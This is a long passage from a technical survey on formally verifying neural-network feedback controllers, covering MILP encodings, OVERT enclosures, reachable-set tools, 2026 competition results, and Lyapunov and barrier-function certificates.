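Covering 0.4 seconds of motion increased the number of binary variables eightfold and the solving time more than a thousandfold. Short horizons can still be useful. A one-step check found a state in which the pendulum was falling to the left and the controller pushed it slightly further left. The mirror-image check on the right found no such state, which suggests the controller had learned from unbalanced examples.

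The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which a MILP can't express. Akintunde and colleagues therefore trained small ReLU networks to approximate the sine and cosine, and encoded those networks instead. The approximation can be very accurate, but the method doesn't bound its error over all states, so a proof about the approximate pendulum might not hold for the original equations. Akintunde and colleagues note that the effect of the error increases with the number of steps.

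### Plants with more than one possible next state

The VerticalCAS pilot has up to three choices of acceleration each second, which gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. VenMAS, the tool that Akintunde, Botoeva and their co-authors built for such plants, can encode these sequences as a single MILP, with extra binary variables that select a choice at each step, or as a separate, simpler MILP for each sequence.

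Whether a single MILP or separate ones are faster depends on how tight the bounds are. In one test, a network steers across a three-by-three grid of slippery ice, where each move may go in the intended direction or to either side of it. Proving that it avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with a single MILP and 10 seconds with separate ones. After each move, the single MILP needs bounds wide enough to cover all three possible positions, which makes its relaxation very loose. Each separate MILP follows one known position. On VerticalCAS, the bounds stayed tight with either approach, so the single MILP was generally faster.

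When the aircraft's initial descent rate was 19.5 feet per second, it stayed at least 100 feet from the intruder's altitude for the full ten seconds, whatever the pilot chose. At faster rates, it could enter the unsafe band for a few seconds before recovering.

### OVERT: enclosing a nonlinear plant

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, object to replacing the plant with a trained imitation, because a proof about the imitation doesn't carry over to the original. OVERT instead encloses the plant's equations between piecewise-linear bounds that are valid everywhere in the range of interest:

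1. Break each equation into simple operations with one input, such as a sine or a square, joined by additions. A product becomes exp(log a + log b), after shifting a and b so that both are positive.
2. Find where each function curves upwards and where it curves downwards.
3. Bound each part with several straight lines. Chords that join points on the curve lie on one side of it, and tangents lie on the other.
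4. Write the bounds with maximum and minimum operations, which a MILP can encode exactly.

For example, sin θ curves downwards between θ = 0 and θ = 1. The chord 0.841θ lies below it, and the tangent at the midpoint, about 0.878θ + 0.041, lies above it. The two lines are at most 0.08 apart. If the sine changes the speed by 0.1·sin θ in each step, the enclosure adds at most 0.008 per step to the uncertainty in the speed. OVERT positions the lines to minimise the area between bound and curve, then moves them slightly outwards to allow for rounding errors.

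More lines give a tighter enclosure but need more binary variables. Sidrane and colleagues found that these extra variables affected solving time less than expected, because it depended mostly on the network's binary variables. They could therefore use enough lines to keep the relative error below 2%.

The enclosure is a relaxation, so a counterexample may include a motion that is impossible for the plant. Simulating the original equations from the same starting point shows whether the counterexample is real.

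#### When to compute a box

OVERT needs a range for each state variable at every step, because the lines depend on it. The method that takes the least computation draws a box around the reachable set after each step and uses it as the initial set for the next. This keeps every program small but discards the relationships between the state variables. Suppose a plant turns a two-number state by 45 degrees at each step. After two steps, the square with both numbers in [−1, 1] has turned by 90 degrees and covers the same region as at the start. If the verifier draws a new box after every step, the computed ranges grow to ±1.41 and then ±2, an error called the wrapping effect.

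Keeping several steps in one MILP avoids the intermediate boxes but brings back the growth in binary variables. As a compromise, OVERT uses one-step boxes to find the ranges, and every five to twenty steps it solves a longer MILP that goes back to the last accurate box. On the 25-step pendulum problem, this proved the property for both controllers tested, while one-step boxes alone were too loose.

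If the user only wants to know whether a property holds, OVERT can skip the accurate boxes and search directly for a trajectory that violates the property. The table compares both versions with two other tools, under a 12-hour time limit. dReal is a general solver for logical formulas with nonlinear equations. The second problem is TORA, a cart on a spring that the network steadies by turning a weight inside it.

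| Method | Pendulum, 25 steps | TORA, 15 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OVERT, computing sets | proved in 99 seconds | proved in 232 seconds |
| OVERT, direct search | proved in 77 seconds | proved in 79 seconds |
| NNV | not proved, 483 seconds | timed out |
| dReal | timed out | proved in 12,655 seconds |

The comparison with NNV isn't entirely fair, because NNV was designed for continuous time and Sidrane and colleagues had to add the discrete-time version themselves. A direct search helped much more with a TORA controller with three layers of 100 neurons, where the search took under 9 minutes instead of more than 18 hours. But computed sets can be used to answer several questions at once. For a car that was supposed to reach a goal within ten steps, the sets never overlapped the goal region, which proved that the controller fails from every starting point.

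OVERT works in discrete time. In its pendulum equations, the speed stays constant for 0.1 seconds and then jumps to a new value, whereas a real pendulum's speed changes continuously. A proof for the discrete model doesn't cover what happens between steps, or the error from replacing smooth motion with jumps.

### Moving a set forward step by step

Most closed-loop tools pass a set through the controller and the plant in turn instead of solving MILPs. The time per step then stays roughly constant unless the sets become more complicated. Accuracy depends on how well the kind of set used preserves the relationship between state and control.

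*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) uses linear bounds on the controller, as in the halving example. For each side of the next set, the method selects the upper or lower bound on each control according to its effect on that side, then finds the worst current state with a small LP. The method requires a linear plant but allows bounded noise in the motion and measurements. An earlier method, Reach-SDP, uses semidefinite programming, which gives tighter sets but takes much longer. Everett and colleagues use some of the time they save to split the initial set into parts. In their comparison, this made the final sets ten times less conservative than Reach-SDP's in half the time. Splitting also helps in the halving example, since cutting [−1, 1] at zero makes both neurons stable and leaves no error.

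NNV represents sets as stars. Each point in a star is a centre point plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear inequalities that limit the weights. The state and the control can share the same weights, which preserves the relationship between them. An exact calculation has to split a star in two whenever a ReLU's input changes sign inside it, so the number of stars can grow very quickly. On the TORA problem above, NNV was tracking nearly two million sets by the eighth step.

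CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products of the numbers that multiply the fixed vectors. They can therefore represent curved sets, which suits nonlinear plants. Even an ordinary zonotope keeps the halving system under control. Its approximation of the two ReLUs gives

x' = 0.5x + (e₂ − e₁)/8,

where e₁ and e₂ are the unknown errors, each between −1 and 1. The range of x' is therefore ±0.75, which is too wide but still shrinking.

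| Method | After one step | After two steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True set | ±0.5 | ±0.25 |
| Control as a separate interval | ±1.5 | ±2.25 |
| Zonotope | ±0.75 | ±0.56 |
| Linear bounds with slopes of 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.25 |
| MILP | ±0.5 | ±0.25 |

For plants that move in continuous time, several tools use Taylor models. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in time and the initial state, plus an interval that contains the error. It covers every moment, including those between samples. Sherlock, an early tool of this type, replaces the network with a polynomial and an error bound so that the network fits into the same calculation. CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network symbolically with the Taylor models, so the control remains a function of the state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified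 Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that a control held constant between samples can be modelled as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero.

Recent work tries to preserve the links over longer periods. *Closing the Loop* (2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that first quickly computes boxes for every step and uses them to set up the relaxations. It then passes linear bounds through the whole sequence without converting them back to boxes in between. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward sets with backward ones. A backward set contains the states from which the system can reach a given target, and it is harder to compute because the verifier has to run the network in reverse.

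### Which methods accept tanh and sigmoid controllers

A single MILP over all the steps is exact only if the controller and the plant are both piecewise linear. The other methods are not exact, and many of them can therefore accept smooth controllers with little change.

| Method | Plant | Controller | Where accuracy is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One MILP for all steps | piecewise linear, discrete time | ReLU | only rounding |
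| OVERT | nonlinear, discrete time | ReLU, or tanh and sigmoid with bounds | bounds on curves, boxes between steps |
| Everett and colleagues | linear, discrete time | ReLU, tanh and others | linear bounds on neurons, shape of the set |
| CORA | linear or nonlinear, continuous time | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | approximations of neurons and plant |
| CROWN-Reach | nonlinear, continuous time | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | linear bounds on neurons, Taylor remainders |

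Each of the last four methods can fail to prove a true property, even for a ReLU controller. Sidrane and colleagues expect OVERT to scale less well with smooth activations, and the only such controller they tried it on was a pendulum controller with a single layer of 25 tanh neurons. The sets it computed were still close to the simulated trajectories.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for verifying physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same computer. The tools were CORA; CROWN-Reach; JuliaReach, which combines zonotopes with Taylor models; and immrax, which uses intervals and flat-sided sets with CROWN bounds. None of them is built on MILP. Most of the benchmarks have nonlinear plants in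 continuous time, and several have sigmoid or tanh controllers, so an exact MILP isn't possible for them.

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 separate problems. The table counts the entries in each tool's results.

| Tool | Proved | Disproved | Undecided | Not listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

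CORA's proof for a pole balanced on a cart covers only a smaller initial set than the problem specifies. No tool settled that problem in full, and none settled the spacecraft docking problem. At least one tool settled each of the other 21 problems.

The immrax results aren't directly comparable with those of the other three tools, because immrax assumes that the controller updates its output continuously, which can change whether a property holds. The other tools proved that a sampled controller brings a pendulum into its safe range within half a second, but immrax found a starting point from which the continuous version takes longer. The immrax results also list a problem about a rotating body as disproved, while the accompanying text describes it as verified.

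Solving times varied widely between tools. A dash means that the tool's results don't include the problem.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 65.6 seconds |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4.7 seconds | 7.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | undecided | 67 seconds | 825 seconds |
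| Quadrotor | 33 seconds | 3,466 seconds | undecided |
| Navigation, standard controller | 411.6 seconds | 134.9 seconds | – |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | 2.3 seconds | 22.5 seconds | 7.6 seconds |

These tools handled the sigmoid controller without particular difficulty. The ReLU controller was harder for JuliaReach, which had to split the initial set into 240 boxes, but that problem also covers 20 seconds of motion instead of 5.

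The two navigation controllers steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. They have the same architecture, but one was trained in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 25 parts for the set-trained controller and 640 for the standard one, which JuliaReach couldn't verify at all. How a network is trained can matter more than which tool verifies it, although this comparison covers only one pair of controllers. It agrees with the results on certified training for image classifiers.

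In the docking problem, a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set grew so large over the 40 seconds that the result was "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The margin is also very small. At the fastest and closest corner of the initial set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so almost any over-approximation will cross it. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities, which leaves a much larger margin.

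The pole on the cart is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds. Ten seconds of motion take 500 control steps, and each can add some error to the set. The controller's network is not especially large. No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and networks of that size are often easy to verify on their own.

### After the last step

A proof that covers ten seconds doesn't constrain what happens afterwards. Sometimes a reachable set can extend the proof to all later times. In the halving example, the set after one step, [−0.5, 0.5], lies inside the initial set, [−1, 1], so no later state can leave [−1, 1]. Akintunde and colleagues' 2018 method similarly stops when another step adds no new states. There may be no such point, however, and the later work on VenMAS proves that no algorithm can decide, for every piecewise-linear closed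 loop, whether it must eventually reach a given set of states. The proof constructs a plant that simulates an arbitrary computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of the plant's state. For many practical controllers, engineers can avoid following the trajectories by finding a Lyapunov function or a barrier function.

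## Proving that a controlled system stays stable or safe for all time

A Lyapunov or barrier function lets a verifier prove a property of every future step by checking a single step. The verifier proves that one step from any state in a region makes progress, whereas reachable-set methods follow a set of states forwards in time. If the step also ends inside the region, the same proof applies to the next step and every step after it.

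### The Lyapunov conditions

Let x be the state, x' the state one step later under the controller, and 0 the target. V is a Lyapunov function on a region around the target if, for some κ between 0 and 1,

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) at every state in the region

Engineers often think of V as the system's energy. Each step removes at least a fixed share κ of it, so if κ = 0.1, less than 1% is left after 44 steps. As V shrinks towards zero, the state approaches the target, the only point where V is zero.

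To check the last condition, the verifier maximises V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x) over the region. The expression is zero at the target, so the condition holds if the maximum is zero, and any state with a positive value is a counterexample. A MILP can't express the strict inequality in the positivity condition, so *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) instead requires V(x) to be at least a small multiple of a weighted distance from the target, and checks this by maximising the shortfall.

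In the halving loop from the previous section, the controller's two ReLU neurons give u = −0.5x, so x' = x + u = 0.5x. Take V(x) = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Then

V(x') − V(x) = 0.5|x| − |x| = −0.5|x|.

With κ = 0.1, the expression to maximise is −0.4|x|, which reaches its maximum of 0 at the target. V, the plant and the controller are all piecewise linear, so a MILP can represent the problem. The MILP needs four binary variables, two for the neurons that the controller shares with V(x) and two for V(x'). It proves convergence for all time with the same number of binary variables that the previous section's MILP needed to cover only two steps.

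A counterexample to these conditions shows only that this V doesn't work. The system may still be stable, and a different V may prove it.

### Why the certified region has to be a sublevel set

Even if V falls at every state in a box, the box may not be safe to start in. Suppose the plant and controller together turn the state x = (x₁, x₂) into x' = (2x₂, 0), and V(x) = |x₁| + 3|x₂|. Then V(x') = 2|x₂|, which is at most two thirds of V(x), so V falls throughout the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1]. But the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0), which is outside the square. The verifier has checked nothing there, and if the plant behaves differently outside the square, the state might never return.

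The remedy is to certify a sublevel set, which contains every state with V(x) below some number ρ. If this set lies inside the checked region, the state can't leave it, because V never rises. Dai and colleagues find ρ by solving another MILP, which minimises V over the edge of the box. In the example the minimum is 1, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the region V < 1 covers a sixth of the square.

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) found a way to certify a larger region. At each state in the box, their verifier checks that either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by enough and the next state is still in the box. The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ. In the example, ρ can now rise to 1.5, because every state with V < 1.5 has |x₂| < 0.5 and so moves to a point inside the square. This doubles the certified area. The method also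 makes training easier, since V no longer has to fall in parts of the box that the proof will never certify. Yang and colleagues find the largest ρ by repeatedly halving the range of values it could take.

### Trouble at the target

The decrease condition has no margin at the target, where both sides are zero. It is therefore hard to prove with a relaxation in any box that contains the target in its interior. For the halving loop on [−δ, δ], the triangle relaxation allows V(x') to be 0.5δ at x = 0, where V(x) is 0, so the upper bound on V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x) is positive however small δ is.

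Cutting the box exactly at x = 0 solves the problem here, so Yang and colleagues changed their verifier's splitting rule to favour cuts through the target. With several state variables, however, V and the plant can bend along diagonal lines through the target, and cuts parallel to the axes don't follow those lines. Exact MILPs avoid the relaxation error but still have solver tolerances, and Dai and colleagues accept a maximum of around 10⁻⁶ as zero.

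Many proofs therefore leave out a small region around the target, such as the states with V(x) ≤ c. Outside this region the condition has a positive margin, so the verifier can prove that the state eventually enters it. The verifier should also check that no step from inside the region leaves it. This is easier than proving that V falls. In the halving loop, for example, such a step ends with V at most 0.5c, well below c. To prove convergence all the way to the target, engineers can often use linear control theory, because a smooth system behaves almost linearly close to its target.

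### Barrier functions

Safety doesn't require convergence. A drone that circles forever never settles, but it may never hit anything either. For this kind of claim, a barrier function B has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0

The system starts in a state where B is at most zero and can never step to one where B is positive. To check this, the verifier maximises B over the initial states, minimises it over the unsafe states, and maximises B(x') over the states with B(x) ≤ 0. If B, the plant and the controller are piecewise linear and the sets are bounded with flat sides, all three problems are MILPs.

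Suppose the halving loop starts in [−1, 1] and any state with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe. Let B(x) = |x| − 1.5, which is at most −0.5 on the initial states and at least 0.5 on the unsafe states. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, |x| is at most 1.5, so the next value of B is at most 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75. B therefore never becomes positive, and the system stays safe for all time.

In continuous time there is no next state, so the verifier checks the direction of motion on the boundary B(x) = 0. The state can't cross the boundary if its velocity there never points towards larger values of B. A ReLU barrier has a constant gradient on each of its affine pieces, so an exact check can go through the pieces that the boundary passes through, one at a time. The gradient jumps where two pieces meet, so corners need separate conditions. At a corner that points out of the safe region, the velocity has to satisfy the condition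 for both pieces, while at a corner that points inwards, one is enough. If the plant is nonlinear, the problem on each piece is nonlinear too, even though B contains only ReLUs.

### Training with a MILP verifier

The conditions assume that somebody already has a suitable V and a controller that makes it fall. Dai and colleagues train two networks for these roles together, using the verifier to supply training examples:

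1. Train both networks on a set of sample states to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions.
2. Solve the two MILPs to find the worst violations in the box.
3. If there are any, add those states to the samples and train again. Otherwise, stop.

The solver usually finds several counterexamples before the worst one, and the method uses them all. A second version, which has no sample set, calculates how the worst violation changes with the networks' weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For this calculation, it fixes the binary variables at their optimal values, which leaves a linear problem whose optimum has a simple formula.

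The function V is a ReLU-type network's output, shifted to be zero at the target, plus a weighted sum of absolute values. The network is probably affine near the target, so without the absolute values V would be negative on one side of the target.

Dai and colleagues say their method is the first to produce a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function for it. They tested it on a pendulum and on two quadrotor models, one confined to a vertical plane ("2D") and one moving in three dimensions. The plant is also a network, trained to imitate the physical equations, and the decrease condition evaluates V at both x and x'. The times below are averages for fairly small boxes.

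| | Pendulum | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State variables | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Hidden neurons in the plant network | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Hidden neurons in the controller | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Hidden neurons in V | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| Neurons in the decrease MILP | 46 | 72 | 116 |
| Time, adding counterexamples | 8.4 seconds | 948 seconds | none within 5 days |
| Time, reducing the worst violation | 224 seconds | 1,005 seconds | 65.7 hours |

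Adding counterexamples was much faster for the pendulum but failed on the largest system, perhaps because a limited number of samples can't cover 12 dimensions. For larger boxes, training took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the 2D quadrotor, although these networks are tiny even compared with the ACAS Xu networks. Dai and colleagues identify the MILPs as the bottleneck.

From 10,000 random starting states, the neural controller brought the 2D quadrotor to its target 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for a standard linear controller. One likely reason is that training accounted for the limits on the rotors' thrust, which the linear design leaves out.

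### Faster proofs with bound propagation

Yang and colleagues replaced the MILPs with α,β-CROWN. During training they look for counterexamples with gradient attacks, which take far less computation than a verifier, and they run the full verification only after training. Because bound propagation handles sines and cosines, they can also use the plant's equations directly instead of a network that approximates them.

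The faster method let Yang and colleagues verify controllers that can't measure the whole state, such as a pendulum controller that measures the angle but not the speed. A second network, called an observer, estimates the missing values. The proof treats the estimation error as part of the state, which doubles the number of state variables. Yang and colleagues report the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers of this kind.

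Training on individual counterexamples removes most violations but doesn't make the verifier's bounds tight. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CT-BaB, which uses certified training instead. Certified training for image classifiers only has to cover a small box around each image, but a Lyapunov proof has to cover the whole region. A single bound over the region would be far too loose, so CT-BaB divides it into smaller boxes. After each pass through them, it halves every box that it can't yet verify, along whichever dimension reduces the loss most. The final verification starts from these boxes, so it doesn't have to repeat the splitting.

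Training could satisfy the conditions by making V so large that it is below ρ at almost no state, but the certified region would then be almost empty. An extra term in the loss prevents this by rewarding a larger region.

| 2D quadrotor controller | Verification, Yang and colleagues | Verification, CT-BaB | Certified region with CT-BaB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measures the full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times larger |
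| Uses an observer | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times larger |

If these sizes are volumes, the regions would be only about 1.6 and 1.9 times wider in each direction, because the first problem has 6 dimensions and the second has 8 (four state variables and their estimation errors). A larger region and a faster proof together are still a clear improvement, and Clip-and-Verify has since further reduced the number of cases in such proofs.

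The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to set up the check by writing V, the controller and the plant as one computation in PyTorch, a machine learning library. In continuous time, the condition is on V's rate of change, which depends on V's gradient. The verifier automatically adds the gradient calculation to the network and bounds that too.

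### Comparing a network with a predictive controller

Engineers may not need to find a Lyapunov function from scratch if the network imitates a controller they already trust. Many networks imitate model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step to plan several steps ahead, then applies only the first control in the plan. This works well, but the solver may be too slow for a small chip that has to respond within microseconds. A network can provide a fast approximation, but it isn't guaranteed to be stable just because the original controller is.

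*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) puts the neural network and the predictive controller into one mixed-integer program. This is possible because, for a linear plant with quadratic costs, the predictive controller's output is a piecewise-linear function of the state. Listing the pieces can be impractical, so the program encodes the optimality conditions of the planning problem instead. Under these conditions, each constraint in the plan is either tight or has a multiplier of zero, and a binary variable can represent which case holds.

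The program can then find the largest difference between the two controllers over all states. Some predictive controllers are designed to keep the system stable under any disturbance up to a known size. If the largest difference is below that size, the system is also stable when the network controls it.

Treating the difference between the network and a trusted controller as a disturbance can give a weaker guarantee than necessary. In the plant x' = x + u, suppose the trusted controller is u = −0.6x and the network computes −0.5x. On [−1, 1] they differ by at most 0.1, so the network's loop is x' = 0.4x + e with |e| ≤ 0.1. This bound proves only that the state ends up within about 0.17 of zero. But the difference shrinks along with x, and a direct check with V = |x| proves that the state converges to zero.

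Schwan and colleagues also give a direct stability condition. Its quadratic terms make the program harder to solve, but in their experiments on a power converter it could verify controllers that earlier methods could not. Both approaches need a stable predictive controller for comparison, and the piecewise-linear encoding relies on a linear model of the plant.

### Combining a hand-made safety proof with a verifier

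For some controlled systems, people can prove by hand which controls are safe, so the verifier only has to check the network. Samuel Teuber and colleagues take this approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs written in it.

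A car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d with speed v and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It can stop in time if v² ≤ 10d. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop. If the controller accelerates the car at 2 metres per second squared for the next half second, the car will cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, from which it needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The acceleration is safe only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away.

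A person can prove once that any controller obeying such a rule avoids a collision for all time, including while the car moves continuously between decisions. The network verifier then has to show that the network's output obeys the rule at every state from which the car can still stop, which involves only one run of the network per state. But the rule contains squares and products, so Teuber and colleagues built Mosaic, a tool that extends ordinary verifiers to polynomial conditions.

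In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used the same logic for a highway car with a neural controller. They proved that the car avoids collisions with neighbouring cars however long the trip lasts, even if its reaction time and braking force vary.

### Control benchmarks in the 2026 competition

The neural network verification competition includes three benchmarks based on problems like these. The table gives proofs and counterexamples, in that order, from Ladner and colleagues' results.

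| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cersyve | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 6 | 1 and 4 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 68 and 12 | 68 and 12 | 0 and 8 | 0 and 9 |
| Nonlinear cruise control | 50 | 34 and 16 | 32 and 17 | 32 and 17 | 18 and 1 |

The cersyve problems concern barrier-type functions for common control tasks with two to six state variables. Each file combines the function with the plant, the controller and the safety limits, so that a verifier can process them as one ordinary network. The verifier has to prove, over the whole bounded state space, that the function's safe region respects the limits and that no step leaves the region. Each function has two versions, one from initial training and one fine-tuned afterwards. The results split evenly between proofs and counterexamples, which would be consistent with fine-tuning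 repairing every function.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests whether tools can prove Lyapunov stability for a 2D quadrotor, with networks trained by CT-BaB. Each problem covers the states where the Lyapunov function V lies between two random values, which excludes the target state. The benchmark network has only 275 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools to prove any of the properties.

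The nonlinear cruise control benchmark is new, and its properties are not yet documented because Ladner and colleagues hadn't received a description from its designers when they wrote their report. It comes only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which allows multiplication, so the properties may contain squared speeds like the braking rule above, but that is a guess. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems and reported 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17, so at least one problem was counted as both proved and refuted. No tool was penalised, which suggests that the extra counterexample missed a true violation by less than the competition's tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

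### What a proof about a model means for the real system

LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. As with the trained imitations in the previous section, a proof about the network doesn't apply to the original equations without a bound on the network's error, let alone to a physical quadrotor.

Dai and colleagues' replacement for the 3D quadrotor had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ for the smaller systems, and a more accurate one would have been too large for the MILP solver. In their simulations, V always fell along trajectories of the replacement but sometimes rose along those of the physical equations. The quadrotor still reached its target every time, which is encouraging evidence but does not prove that it is stable.

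An average error over samples isn't enough to repair the proof, because the error at some untested state could be much larger. Suppose instead that somebody proves that the replacement's next state is never off by more than δ. If V changes by at most L times the distance between two states, the real next state satisfies

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Lδ.

V still falls whenever it is above Lδ/κ, and once it is below that level it stays there. The real system then settles near the target, perhaps not exactly on it, provided that this level is below ρ and the error can't push the state out of the checked region. In the halving loop, κ can be as high as 0.5 and L is 1, so an error of up to 0.01 per step leaves the state within 0.02 of zero. If the error also shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target, the system can still converge to the target exactly. For example, an error of up to 0.1|x|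 gives |x'| ≤ 0.6|x|.

A MILP can include the replacement error by adding a variable e between −δ and δ to each component of the next state, which needs no new binary variables. The bound δ must be proved separately, which could be done with enclosures like OVERT's or a verifier for general nonlinear functions. Yang and colleagues avoid the replacement error by using the original equations in the verifier.

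Sensor noise can enter the program in a similar way. The controller receives x + n instead of x, while V still depends on the true state. In the halving loop this gives x' = 0.5x − 0.5n, so noise of up to 0.02 has the same effect as the model error of 0.01. In their observer-based proofs, Yang and colleagues allow the initial estimate to be wrong but assume that every measurement is exact.

Uncertain physical constants can be harder, because they often multiply other variables. If the control in the loop acts with an unknown strength b between 0.8 and 1.2, then x' = x + bu contains the product bu, which a MILP can't represent exactly. With V = |x|, checking the two extreme values of b is enough, because V is convex and so reaches its maximum at one of them. The next state is then between 0.4x and 0.6x, so the loop is stable for every b in the range. A general ReLU network isn't convex, so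 checking only the extremes may not be enough for a learned V.

Errors in the model of the controlled system can change whether a property holds. *NNV* (2020) describes a cruise controller with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons, trained on a linear model of the car. With that model, safety depended on the initial speed of the car in front. With a more realistic nonlinear model, the same controller was unsafe at every speed tested.

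No verifier can prove how far a physical machine departs from its equations, so engineers have to estimate the bound δ on this difference from measurements, which cover only the conditions they tested. A worn rotor or a gust of wind could push the difference above δ. A deployed controller therefore also needs a monitor that compares each predicted state with the measured one and switches to a safe fallback if they differ by too much.
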